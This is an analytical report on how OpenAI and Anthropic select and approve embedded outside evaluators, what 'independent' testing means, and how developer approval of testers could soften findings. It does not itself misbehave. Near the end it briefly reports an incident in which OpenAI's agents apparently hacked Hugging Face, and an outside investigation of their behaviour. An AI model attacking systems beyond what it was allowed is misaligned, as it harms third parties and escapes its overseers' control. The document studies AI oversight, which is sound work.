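Goodfire's case also makes it hard to see how a developer could screen for conflicts of interest on the public's behalf. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that Goodfire turned down a takeover approach from OpenAI because it thought it could be more valuable without the deal, and he tells readers to draw their own conclusions about its motives. The refusal shows some independence, but Goodfire may also hope for a better offer later. Because OpenAI is the other party to the possible conflict, a check run by OpenAI would be of little use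 in finding it.

### Which teams OpenAI approves person by person

The day after OpenAI announced the pilots, Mother Jones reported that "in many cases" the company approves each member of the research teams and chooses which staff they speak to. The magazine doesn't identify which evaluators each of these powers applies to.

The claim about approving team members holds for Transluce, but the claim about choosing employees is less certain. Mother Jones writes that Transluce can reach only researchers whom OpenAI has approved in advance, but Transluce's own list of terms doesn't mention conversations with employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees.

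Several outlets report that OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to, but none reports who approved the six researchers. Neither power is confirmed for METR or Goodfire. The public evidence therefore confirms that OpenAI approves individual testers at only one of the four organisations, which does not support "many cases".

Mother Jones may still be right. Its reporter could have seen terms that other outlets left out, and it would be odd for OpenAI to insist on approving Transluce's staff for a six-week stay while letting Apollo send anyone it liked for four months. OpenAI must check everyone who gets a login in some way, but it is not known whether it can refuse Apollo's, METR's and Goodfire's people at its discretion or only if they fail a security check. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, which is a reason to want the documents but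 not to dismiss the report.

### How far the pilots fall short of employee-level access

Nobody outside OpenAI seems to think the pilots provide the employee-like access that Altman promised. Transluce states that its access "is not comparable". Von Arx objected that the pilots' scopes are very narrow and that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She asked people to imagine being an employee who could discuss company information only with colleagues on an approved list. She thinks interviews matter because employees point out what outside researchers are missing.

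Mother Jones adds that OpenAI dictates different terms to each assessor, with large differences in time and access, which makes the pilots hard to compare. If Apollo reports more problems than Transluce, readers won't know whether the models behaved worse on Apollo's questions or Apollo found more because it had four months instead of six weeks.

Mowshowitz is pleased that the pilots exist, since nobody forced OpenAI to run them. But OpenAI presented them as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and left out Altman's stronger pledge, which looks to him like a retreat. He hopes the pilots will lead OpenAI to keep the original promise. His reading of the two commitments seems right, because the Accord asks for an independent evaluator without specifying what that evaluator should see, and a narrow pilot can satisfy that.

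OpenAI's defence is that embedded evaluation is new. Spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that no standards for it exist yet and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, wrote that assessors get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. That is probably true of the systems each team is studying. But assessors, unlike employees, can't follow a surprising result into a neighbouring system without renegotiating a contract.

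Better access might not give evaluators more freedom over whom they send. Companies choose their employees, check their backgrounds and can sack them. A developer that gives outsiders the same view of its systems will probably want similar powers over them, and will be able to justify those powers more easily than it could for a tester who sees only a checkpoint. Critics of the November pilots mostly asked for wider access and paid less attention to who picks the testers, but a developer could grant that access and take more control over the testers in the same contract.

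### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic's arrangement, which gives six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, comes closer to what both companies promised. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic is encouraging its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Apollo's researchers, by contrast, need OpenAI's approval to talk to an employee who isn't on the list. Whether Anthropic's encouragement works will depend on how safe its staff feel, but they at least know that the company permits these conversations.

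Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR can publicly challenge these redactions without revealing what Anthropic removed.

Who chose the six is unknown. Reuters reports their number and their access, but not how METR or Anthropic selected them, whether Anthropic rejected anyone, how long they will stay or whether Anthropic can remove any of them. Anthropic chose METR, but it could have left the choice of people to METR or approved each one, as OpenAI does with Transluce. The reported terms fit both. Anthropic's lack of a veto over findings doesn't show which it did, because a developer can approve everyone on a team and then let the team publish freely.

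Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Like those inspectors, METR's evaluators work inside the firm and see its records. But regulators assign bank inspectors under legal powers, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it.

METR is also the only evaluator with terms this good. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, which Reuters describes as follows:

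| Tier | Access | Publication | Known to be in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrowly scoped investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can object publicly | No one reported |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

Reuters reports that SecureBio is assessing what Anthropic's August 2026 risk report says about chemical and biological weapons, after a trial run on the previous report. When SecureBio finishes, Anthropic may give it more access and more freedom to publish. Anthropic will make that decision just after reading SecureBio's opinion of its work, and SecureBio's staff know this. Starting small is still understandable with an evaluator the company doesn't know well.

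Faculty's position is less settled. In September, Anthropic named Faculty its first embedded evaluator, to work on model evaluations, adversarial testing and whether models behave as intended. Anthropic was then still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report, and METR, not Faculty, ended up with employee-level access. Anthropic described its partnerships other than METR's as at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Anthropic is also in talks with Hugging Face.

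Past working relationships seem to matter a lot in these agreements. METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, a year before its staff got their laptops. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms until they have established a working relationship. A new firm therefore has to satisfy Anthropic before it gets the freedom that would make its findings most convincing.

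There's some evidence that working with Anthropic hasn't made METR timid. On 5 November METR published a review of what Anthropic's August report said about the risks of automating AI research. NPR reports that a METR assessment of how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own model development alarmed people in the field and led to calls for regulation. It isn't clear whether any of the six embedded staff worked on it. An organisation chosen to flatter Anthropic probably wouldn't have written such an uncomfortable report, though a single report can't show that Anthropic would welcome every METR researcher.

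### What the companies asked for in October

Reuters reported that the negotiations before these agreements had covered tougher controls on individual testers. Two people familiar with the talks, who spoke anonymously, said the companies feared embedded staff could carry proprietary information to rivals. One of them said the measures under discussion included having company employees observe the embedded teams at work and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

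An observer would affect what testers learn even without interfering. Employees would be answering questions in front of a colleague, and the company would learn about the testers' leads while they were still following them. By contrast, METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff. Neither Transluce's published terms nor the reports on METR's placement at Anthropic mention observers. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with unlisted employees, which gives OpenAI some of the oversight an observer would provide, but only over those conversations.

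A ban on working at two developers at once could apply to individuals or to whole organisations, and Reuters' wording does not make clear which. OpenAI signed with METR a month after METR's staff moved into Anthropic, so the companies evidently did not agree to a ban on whole organisations, unless METR's work at OpenAI has to wait until its team leaves Anthropic. A ban on individuals could still be in force, in which case METR would need two separate teams. It can probably afford them, since it announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Under such a ban, an organisation with one leading virologist would have to choose which company she tests.

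Such a ban would do little by itself to protect secrets. A tester could leave OpenAI one week and start at Anthropic the next, remembering everything she had seen. A developer worried about that would also want a cooling-off period to keep her from working with its rivals for some months. The reports on the talks and the finished agreements don't mention one. Either the companies settled for confidentiality agreements, or the contracts include cooling-off periods that nobody has described.

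Anthropic said it was inaccurate to describe all its discussions as seeking significant control over publications, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Reuters printed no reply from either company about observers or parallel work, so the only evidence for those two measures is one anonymous source, who described proposals that were still under discussion.

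According to Reuters' sources, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had shifted. The evaluators had some bargaining power because both chief executives had made public promises in September and more than 200 researchers had signed an open letter setting out minimum conditions. OpenAI had also said in September that developers and assessors should disclose conflicts of interest. That principle would apply to the companies' ties to their evaluators as well as the testers' ties to rivals. The developers made concessions mainly on publication. Their control over who may come in remained much harder for outsiders to determine, as the table below shows; "unclear" marks points that the announcements and reports described above leave open.

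| Agreement | Team and length | Who chooses the organisation | Who chooses the people | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Transluce | Size unstated; six weeks | OpenAI | Transluce supplies the staff and OpenAI must approve them | No published rule; OpenAI controls the devices and workspace |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six people; four months | OpenAI | Unclear for the testers; OpenAI selects the employees they may question | Unclear |
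| OpenAI and METR | Unclear | OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Unclear | OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic and METR | Six people; length unclear | Anthropic | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic and SecureBio | Unclear; one chapter of a risk report | Anthropic | Unclear | Unclear; Anthropic decides whether to widen access |
| Anthropic and Faculty | Unclear | Anthropic | Unclear | Unclear |

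## What independence means and which parts of it tester approval touches

When a developer calls a test independent, it might mean that somebody else chose the testers, that the company didn't pay them, or that they could publish what they liked. A test can meet one of these conditions and fail another. METR (2026) described its test of GPT-5.6 Sol as "an independent external evaluation", in a post that opens with a frank note about a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI's right to review and approve the text. The description is accurate if "independent" refers to METR's methods and judgement, but not if it also covers publication.

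### Six parts of independence

The independence of a test depends on who selected the testers, who could remove them, who paid, who set the scope and method, who controlled the conclusions, and who controlled publication. Different parties often control different parts of a single test. One example is METR's November 2026 assessment of how fast Anthropic is developing its models. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Anthropic invited METR, supplied internal data over about 11 weeks and let it interview employees. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions". In the same post, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he wrote "We redacted a lot", explaining that the details were commercially sensitive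 and could help others go faster. By his account, METR controlled its conclusions, but Anthropic kept part of the evidence from the public.

The table compares that assessment with two others from 2026.

| Part of independence | METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | METR on Anthropic's pace | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting the testers | OpenAI gave METR access; who approved its staff is unknown | Anthropic invited METR; who approved its staff is unknown | OpenAI chose Transluce and must approve its embedded staff |
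| Removing them | Unknown | Unknown | No published rule |
| Paying | METR takes no fee; AI companies give it access and tokens | The same | No payment from OpenAI, which covers computing and equipment |
| Scope and method | METR's own tasks, on the model versions OpenAI supplied | METR's analysis, on the data Anthropic supplied | An agreed subject; Transluce may use some of its own tools |
| Conclusions | METR, in a text that OpenAI had to approve | METR | Transluce |
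| Publication | OpenAI had to approve the post | METR, with Anthropic's redactions | Transluce, but OpenAI can request redactions and bars results on internal-only models |

Approving testers by name gives a developer control over who is selected, and probably over who is removed, because the developer can withdraw its approval unless the contract forbids it. Approval is separate from payment, since OpenAI can turn down a Transluce researcher without paying Transluce anything, and a developer could pay an evaluator's whole bill without learning who worked on the test. Approving staff also gives the developer no say over the text of a report.

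Tester approval affects method and conclusions indirectly. On a small team like METR's, refusing one person can change what the testers try even if the test plan stays the same. Colleagues can also reach different conclusions. According to NDTV, METR's team had some internal disagreements about Anthropic's pace, although the group concluded that the company's rate of improvement had doubled. If colleagues can disagree about the same company, the published estimate depends partly on who is on the team.

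### Independence in fact and in appearance

Financial auditors distinguish between independence in fact and independence in appearance. A tester is independent in fact if nothing sways her judgement, and independent in appearance if an informed outsider would have no reason to suspect that something does. Outsiders can't directly observe what sways her judgement, so they have to rely on appearance.

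In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, a critical blog post about evaluators' conflict-of-interest rules, Bak-Coleman (2026) points out that one evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job. The assessment's checklist correctly recorded "No" for simultaneous employment, since the evaluator was only discussing a job. Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures, so METR seems to have disclosed the talks even though the checklist question didn't require it. The evaluator may have been fair, but an informed outsider would still have reason to wonder whether the talks affected the assessment.

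A developer's veto over testers can also damage the appearance of independence without affecting anyone's judgement. But the distinction between independence in fact and in appearance was made for individual auditors, and it misses how selection can change a team's judgement. Suppose an evaluator proposes nine people and the developer refuses the three who worry most about the model. The other six may all be honest and unswayed. Each is independent in fact, yet their collective judgement differs from that of the team the evaluator proposed. If the refusals stay secret, the team also looks independent to outsiders.

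### The organisation and its members

Most definitions of independence concern the evaluator organisation. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the open letter that researchers signed in September, defines a "meaningfully independent" evaluator mainly by who owns it, who governs it and how it earns money. An organisation can meet these criteria even if a member of its team hopes for a job at the developer.

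A firm can also have a tie to a rival developer that its individual researchers lack. Bak-Coleman notes that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, before OpenAI chose the firm for its embedded assessments. If OpenAI screened each Goodfire researcher for personal ties to Anthropic, it might find none. Bak-Coleman adds that it isn't clear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, so the investment may have no practical effect.

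People also move between evaluator organisations. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, an earlier post by Bak-Coleman (2026), lists recurring names, including a METR board member who had been a founding adviser at Transluce. OpenAI chose both organisations for its pilots. The overlap doesn't make either one biased, but a developer that invites four evaluators may get fewer than four separate points of view.

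Approving testers by name lets a developer influence who does the testing without changing the testing organisation's formal independence. METR could keep its donors, its board and its right to publish, and still send a team that the developer had selected from METR's staff. An outsider who checked only METR's funding, governance and publishing rights would not see the developer's influence.

### What current standards and papers require

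AEF-1 is a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluator organisations, published it in 2025. A reference note in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists METR, Transluce, SecureBio and the research organisation RAND among the Forum's eight founding members, and records that the European AI Office endorsed the standard's key provisions. According to Adan and colleagues' summary, AEF-1 calls for evaluators to have sufficient technical access, computing power and time, and autonomy over scope, methods and the presentation of results. It also requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator", and that the evaluator disclose potential conflicts of interest.

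A checklist question in AEF-1 asks whether any staff working on the evaluation also work for the developer or its direct competitors. None of the provisions that Bak-Coleman quotes covers whether the developer approved the team, so an evaluator could answer all of them honestly without mentioning that the developer had refused half its nominees. The phrase "organizational control" is more naturally read as covering ownership and governance, since a veto over one project's staff leaves the evaluator free to run everything else as it likes. A strict reader might argue that such a veto is also a form of organizational control.

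Bak-Coleman mainly objects that the employment question covers only current jobs. PNAS, by contrast, counts competing interests from the 48 months before a paper's submission. He gives the example of a contributor to METR's Frontier Risk Report who had recently left OpenAI, which the report covered. The report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't show the earlier job. Such gaps make it easier for developers to justify screening testers themselves, although that screening is little use when the developer is a party to the conflict, as with Goodfire.

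Brundage and colleagues set a more demanding standard for what they call frontier AI auditing, in which outsiders use non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims. They want auditors to be free from commercial or political influence. They also propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can support. They recommend level 1, the peak of current practice, as a baseline. Level 2 is a near-term goal for the leading companies, in which auditors use more non-public information, rely less on what the company says and examine the company as a whole. At level 4, an auditor could rule out any materially significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues don't think levels 3 and 4 are feasible yet.

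The levels measure how much an auditor can check without trusting the company, and a veto over individuals does more harm at the higher levels. A level 1 auditor already depends heavily on information from the developer, so accepting its choice of people adds one more dependency to many. A level 4 auditor would be claiming to have ruled out deception by a company that might have refused the person most likely to notice it. The summary of the proposals doesn't address this problem. It recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing in either direction, which a regulator could enforce without asking the developer about anyone. It also suggests sharing the most sensitive information with only a subset of the auditing team, on site and under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement, but doesn't specify who should pick the subset.

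Adan and colleagues define an evaluation as independent when testers can use their own judgement about methods and results, and communicate their findings, without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the infrastructure. Testers must also be able to run and repeat the tests and to keep going over time. Adan and colleagues distinguish design authority, the power to decide what to test and how, from infrastructure authority, which is control of the computing power, data, funding and model access that a test needs. Among the twelve African evaluation projects they studied, those with design authority but not infrastructure authority were never more than partially independent.

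That finding applies to all external testing before release, because a pre-release model runs on the developer's computers and the developer therefore always controls the most important piece of infrastructure. By this framework, METR and Transluce would be only partly independent even if they picked every tester themselves. The framework has no separate heading for approval of individual staff. Such approval would fit best under access, which includes eligibility criteria and the other terms on which a provider lets people in.

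Evaluators' statements about independence mostly concern money and publication. METR wrote that companies in its Frontier Risk Report pilot had no right to approve the industry-wide report, which it called a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. It also acknowledged that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Transluce's announcement is the exception because it lists staff selection as a separate term, alongside access, compensation and escalation. Transluce claims editorial control over its report, and OpenAI's redactions won't apply to the version that goes to the Safety and Security Committee. The public can therefore judge Transluce's terms on approval, pay and publication separately.

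### The argument against approved testers

People who object to approved testers rarely spell out their reasoning, but it goes roughly like this:

1. The developer has an interest in the result.
2. It can refuse individual testers.
3. Nobody outside sees the refusals.
4. So nobody should call the result independent.

A developer has an interest in what testers publish about its models. Anthropic was about to offer its shares to the public when METR published its assessment, and investors might have cared a good deal about the contents. A developer also needs bad news, because a company that fools itself about a dangerous model may end up with something like the Hugging Face attack. McCandlish welcomed METR's uncomfortable report, writing that many of its conclusions matched his own. But a private report can give the developer all the bad news it needs, and the developer may still not want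 the public to read it. This interest won't necessarily lead a developer to prefer lenient testers, since it might welcome a high score for coding ability and dread one for deception.

It's less clear how far developers can refuse individuals. The only case confirmed by public evidence is Transluce, where OpenAI's stated grounds are security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. An evaluator can also withdraw and say why, which would embarrass a company that had promised independent testing. These points count against the idea that a developer can shape a team however it likes, but they count less against more ordinary pressure. An evaluator that hopes for another invitation may not propose its most abrasive researcher, and then the developer never has to refuse anyone. Bak-Coleman makes a related criticism of AEF-1, that it can't stop the prospect of future access from influencing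 current evaluations.

The public cannot see a developer's refusals, but an evaluator organisation knows whom it proposed and whom the developer turned down, and it could publish the number unless its contract forbids that. The secrecy therefore comes from particular agreements and would be easy to change. This is not true of testers whom a developer recruits directly, because each rejected applicant knows only about her own case and no outside organisation could notice a pattern.

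Even if all three premises are true, the result may still be independent, because an approved tester may be as tough as a refused one. Developers also choose the testing organisation, usually without critics concluding that METR's or Apollo's findings are worthless. Approving individuals differs because outsiders can see less of it. When OpenAI picks Apollo, the choice is public, and anyone can look up Apollo's record and discount its findings accordingly. When a developer refuses one Apollo researcher, outsiders don't know that it happened or which views the team lost.

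The premises support a more modest conclusion, that outsiders can't tell whether the result is independent. That makes a developer's use of "independent" misleading, because readers of a system card will assume the company can back it up. But it doesn't justify calling the testers biased. Evidence on how much the choice of testers changes the findings would make the argument stronger or weaker.

### What to call the testing in four cases

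System cards have three common words for outside testing, with different meanings. "External" means only that the testers aren't on the developer's staff. "Third-party" suggests a separate organisation, but doesn't specify who chose it or what it did. The Frontier Model Forum uses "third-party assessments" both for checks on the developer's own tests and for assessments that use different methods. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) criticises "company-selected vendors for third-party assessments", so in its usage an assessment can be third-party even when the developer chooses the assessor.

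Some readers will assume that a third party is also independent. *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), an article from Stanford University's AI institute, Stanford HAI, seems to assume this when it says third-party evaluations are crucial partly because they are independent from company interests. "Independent" is the strongest of these terms, but it is rarely defined. The White House Accord, as quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), calls for "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and a company can sign it without saying which of the six parts of independence it means.

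Four hypothetical cases show how much the details of approval matter. In each, the developer pays the testers nothing and the evaluator controls what it publishes.

Suppose first that a contract lets the developer veto testers, but the developer never does. The veto may still have influenced whom the evaluator proposed, and only the evaluator knows whether it did. If the evaluator states that it proposed its first-choice team and that the developer accepted everyone, the developer can reasonably call the test independent. Without such a statement, "third-party" is the safer term, because outsiders can't tell whether the veto kept certain people off the list.

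A developer might refuse one person because she once leaked another client's files, and show the evaluator the proof. Almost any careful evaluator would also have rejected her, whatever it expected her to find. If the evaluator then chooses her replacement and reports that the developer refused one person on security grounds, "independent" is still a fair description. But this depends on what counts as a leak. OpenAI removed Labenz from the GPT-4 red team for talking to people outside the company, one of whom, by his account, was a member of OpenAI's board. A developer that counted that as a leak could use a security rule to keep out people who report problems to its overseers. The evaluator therefore needs to see what the person disclosed and to whom, and should be free to dispute the refusal.

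A developer that approves testers by published criteria can call them "independent" only if the criteria amount to vetting, such as checks on identity, criminal record and current employers, and leave the developer no free choice. Published rules can also limit a person's role instead of excluding them. Bak-Coleman describes such a rule at the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology. Panel members with ties to a competitor of the company whose product is under discussion may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations that the tie affects. A developer could similarly let a researcher who once worked at a rival design tests without giving her access to the model's architecture. If the criteria are precise and the evaluator can contest decisions, "independent" is justified, and the system card should link to the criteria.

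In the last case the developer freely picks every tester and then has no say over what they find or publish. Readers can trust that the developer didn't rewrite anyone's findings, but the findings as a group still reflect its choice of testers. It could select six honest biologists who all think that models give novices little help, and get six honest, reassuring reports. The system card can call this testing "external", or "third-party" if the testers work for an outside organisation. It shouldn't call the whole exercise independent, but it could say that the testers reached their conclusions independently.

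| Case | Strongest fair wording | What the system card should add |
|---|---|---|
| A veto never used | "Independent" if the evaluator confirms it sent its first choices, otherwise "third-party" | That the developer had a veto and refused nobody |
| A veto used once for a proven leak | "Independent" | The number refused, the kind of reason, and who chose the replacement |
| Approval by published criteria | "Independent" if the criteria are precise and the evaluator can contest decisions | A link to the criteria |
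| A free choice of people with no say over findings | "External" or "third-party", with "independent" only for the conclusions | That the developer picked the testers |

Critics could fairly object to "independent" even in the three veto cases, because the developer still chose the organisation. A system card that names the evaluator at least discloses that choice, and it can disclose approval of staff just as easily. METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol puts its note on the non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI's approval directly above the summary, so readers see it before they reach the word "independent". One more sentence there could tell them whether OpenAI had also approved the people who did the work.

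## How approving the testers can change what testing finds

Disclosing that a developer approved its testers helps readers only if approval can change the results. Approval might do so in three ways, none of which requires bad faith. The developer may refuse the people most likely to find a flaw. The testers it approves may test or report less critically in the hope of being invited back. And evaluator organisations may propose only the staff they expect the developer to accept.

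### Refused testers, softened reports and safe nominations

A developer can weaken a test by accident if its reasons for refusing testers tend to rule out people who are good at finding flaws. A former employee may know which systems worried the developer's engineers, but a conflict-of-interest check would catch her tie to the company. Someone who tested a rival's model last month has seen failures worth looking for in this one, but the developer may treat her as a leak risk. A researcher known for harsh reports on AI companies has probably had a lot of practice at finding problems. An ordinary check could exclude all three. Concern about secrecy led OpenAI to remove a keen tester, Labenz, who by his own account was one of the busiest members of the GPT-4 red team.

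Screening can also improve a team. If a developer turns away people who can't write a decent prompt, the people who remain will find more.

Once approved, testers can soften their findings without noticing. They make many small decisions, such as which lead to follow when there is time for only one, whether a strange transcript deserves another day, or how hard to fight a proposed redaction. If most of these decisions go slightly the developer's way, the report can be too mild even if every sentence in it is true. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that their privileged access "comes at a cost".

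That pressure exists whenever a developer chooses the organisation, but approving named people also puts it on each tester. If the developer chooses only the organisation, a METR employee who writes a harsh report puts METR's access at risk. If it also approves individuals, she risks her own place, and the developer can carry on working with her more agreeable colleagues. Developers also have a reason to approve credible testers. Marc Warner, the chief executive of Faculty, told Reuters that evaluators are only useful if people can trust their reports, and a developer that wants to convince sceptics gains little from a tester known for going easy on companies. This incentive works only if outsiders can recognise such a tester, which is hard because a slightly mild report looks much like a fair one.

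Evaluator organisations can also narrow the team themselves by leaving their most abrasive researchers off the list, even though the developer might have accepted them. An over-cautious organisation could exclude more people this way than the developer would.

### Damaging findings and clean reports

If a team approved by the developer reports that it got past a model's safeguards, the approval is no reason to doubt the report. Any bias in approval should favour people who find or report less, which would make such a report less likely. Damaging findings are also easier to check, because they usually come with a transcript or a method that others can repeat.

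A report of no problems is different because its value depends on how well the team searched, and therefore on who was on it. If readers learn that the developer could have kept out the best testers, they should be less reassured that the others found nothing.

This asymmetry has limits. Some alarming results help the developer, since a model that scores high on a test of hacking ability may also appeal to customers. Readers should therefore ask whether a finding actually hurts the company that approved the testers. Even when it does, its credibility doesn't extend to the rest of the report. A report that documents one embarrassing flaw can make its writers look fearless, and readers may then be too quick to assume that the model has no other flaws.

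### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. An evaluator organisation has 20 qualified experts, and the model to be tested has a particular flaw. Five are strong testers who would each find the flaw with probability 0.6, and the other 15 would each find it with probability 0.1. The organisation picks three experts at random, and each searches independently.

The team misses the flaw only if all three members miss it. A strong tester misses it with probability 0.4 and an ordinary one with probability 0.9, so the team's chance of missing it depends on how many strong testers the draw includes.

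| Strong testers on the team | Number of possible teams | Chance that the team misses the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 455 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% |
| One | 525 | 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 32.4% |
| Two | 150 | 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 14.4% |
| Three | 10 | 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% |

Averaged over all 1,140 possible teams, the chance of finding the flaw is about 54%. If the developer bars three of the five strong testers and the organisation draws its team at random from everyone else, the chance falls to 41%. If the developer bars all five, only ordinary testers are left and the chance falls to 27%.

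Suppose that 100 of 200 models have the flaw, and that testers never report a flaw that isn't there. If the developer bars all five strong testers, the team gives clean reports to all 100 models without the flaw and to about 73 of the 100 with it. A model with a clean report then has about a 42% chance of having the flaw (73 of 173), compared with 50% before testing.

| Whom the developer bars | Chance that the team finds the flaw | Chance that the flaw exists after a clean report |
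|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 54% | 31% |
| Three of the five strong testers | 41% | 37% |
| All five strong testers | 27% | 42% |

A reader who doesn't know about any refusals will use the top row, which assumes nobody was barred. If the developer barred all five, she will put the risk at 31% when it is 42%. The difference would be smaller if the flaw were less likely to begin with. At a starting probability of 10%, a clean report should lower the probability to about 5% with nobody barred and about 7% with all five barred. If the team reports the flaw, the probability is 100% in every row, because the example rules out false alarms.

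The refusals do harm here only because the developer refused the strong testers. If it refused three people at random, the team would still find the flaw 54% of the time on average. If it refused three ordinary testers, the chance would rise to 58%. Outsiders who learn only that a developer refused three people therefore can't tell whether the refusals made the test better or worse.

The example also assumes that the organisation picks testers at random, but a good one would have some idea who its best people are. If it always sent its three strongest available testers, the team would find the flaw 94% of the time with nobody barred. With three of the five barred, it could still send the other two, and the team would find the flaw 86% of the time. With all five barred, the figure would fall back to 27%. An organisation with several strong testers can therefore cope quite well with a few refusals,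 as long as it has some strong testers left.

The same calculation can include softened reports. If the developer bars nobody, but one time in four the team leaves the flaw out of its report or plays it down so much that readers miss it, the chance that readers learn of the flaw falls from 54% to 41%. That is as bad as barring three of the five strong testers, but the developer would have no rejected testers to disclose.

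Real testers are not independent in the way the example requires. They share leads, which raises a good team's chances, and colleagues trained in the same place may all overlook the same thing. Nobody knows the true probabilities either.

### Evidence that auditors and evaluators soften reports

The best evidence on softening comes from factory audits. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required many polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Audit teams had to meet technical standards, the regulator could strike off any auditor who cheated, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet plants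 that reported a price had paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, well below what Duflo and colleagues thought the measurements cost, so some auditors were apparently not taking all of them.

The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, who received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year the researchers tied pay to accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

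Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant meeting the pollution standard. Many of these false readings sat just below the legal limit, where they were unlikely to draw the regulator's attention. Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants.

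Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firms reported more pollution when the researchers had assigned them than when the plant had hired them. The improvement therefore came from changing what a firm stood to gain from a lenient report, not from replacing bad firms with good ones. Plants could choose their own auditors under the old system, so a firm had reason to build what Duflo and colleagues call "a reputation for leniency". But the comparison tracks firms rather than individual auditors, so it can't rule out that a firm sent different staff to the two groups of plants.

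The experiment can't show how much of this came from taking the choice of auditor away from the plants, because it changed assignment, pay and checking together. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge this, and they don't think random assignment would have been enough if the fee hadn't covered the cost of the work. Auditors' readings rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when accuracy pay began, though other changes at the same time could have contributed. An AI developer that gave up its say over testers might therefore see little change in the testers' reports if nobody checked their work.

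There are two other reasons not to apply the 80% figure to AI. The plants paid their auditors, whereas METR and Transluce take no fee from the developers they test. A second visit can also measure a plant's true pollution level, but a second team that finds no flaw in a model may have missed it too. The experiment does show that formally qualified professionals with a lot to lose will slant their reports when the party they are reporting on controls their next job.

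The closest evidence from AI is an admission by the three investigators from METR and Redwood who examined the Hugging Face attack. Their 91-page analysis came out the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page account, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

In a footnote to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators write that METR's work depends on strong working relationships with companies. They were also "consciously aware" that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents in future. They say these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

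The evaluators themselves say that access affected how they wrote and edited the report. They don't say it affected what they looked for or concluded. They give no example of a changed passage, so readers can't tell whether they softened a word or cut a paragraph. Their main stated worry was for the public interest, since future incidents might go without any outside investigation, though the remark about working relationships suggests that METR's own position mattered as well. The pressure came from depending on voluntary invitations, so it would have existed even if METR had picked the three investigators without consulting OpenAI.

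OpenAI had other ways to influence the text. It could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the investigation, which it had agreed from the start to let the investigators describe. For intellectual property reasons, it limited them to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' chains of thought, although their private report contained more than 100. They paraphrased some of the rest. They also changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

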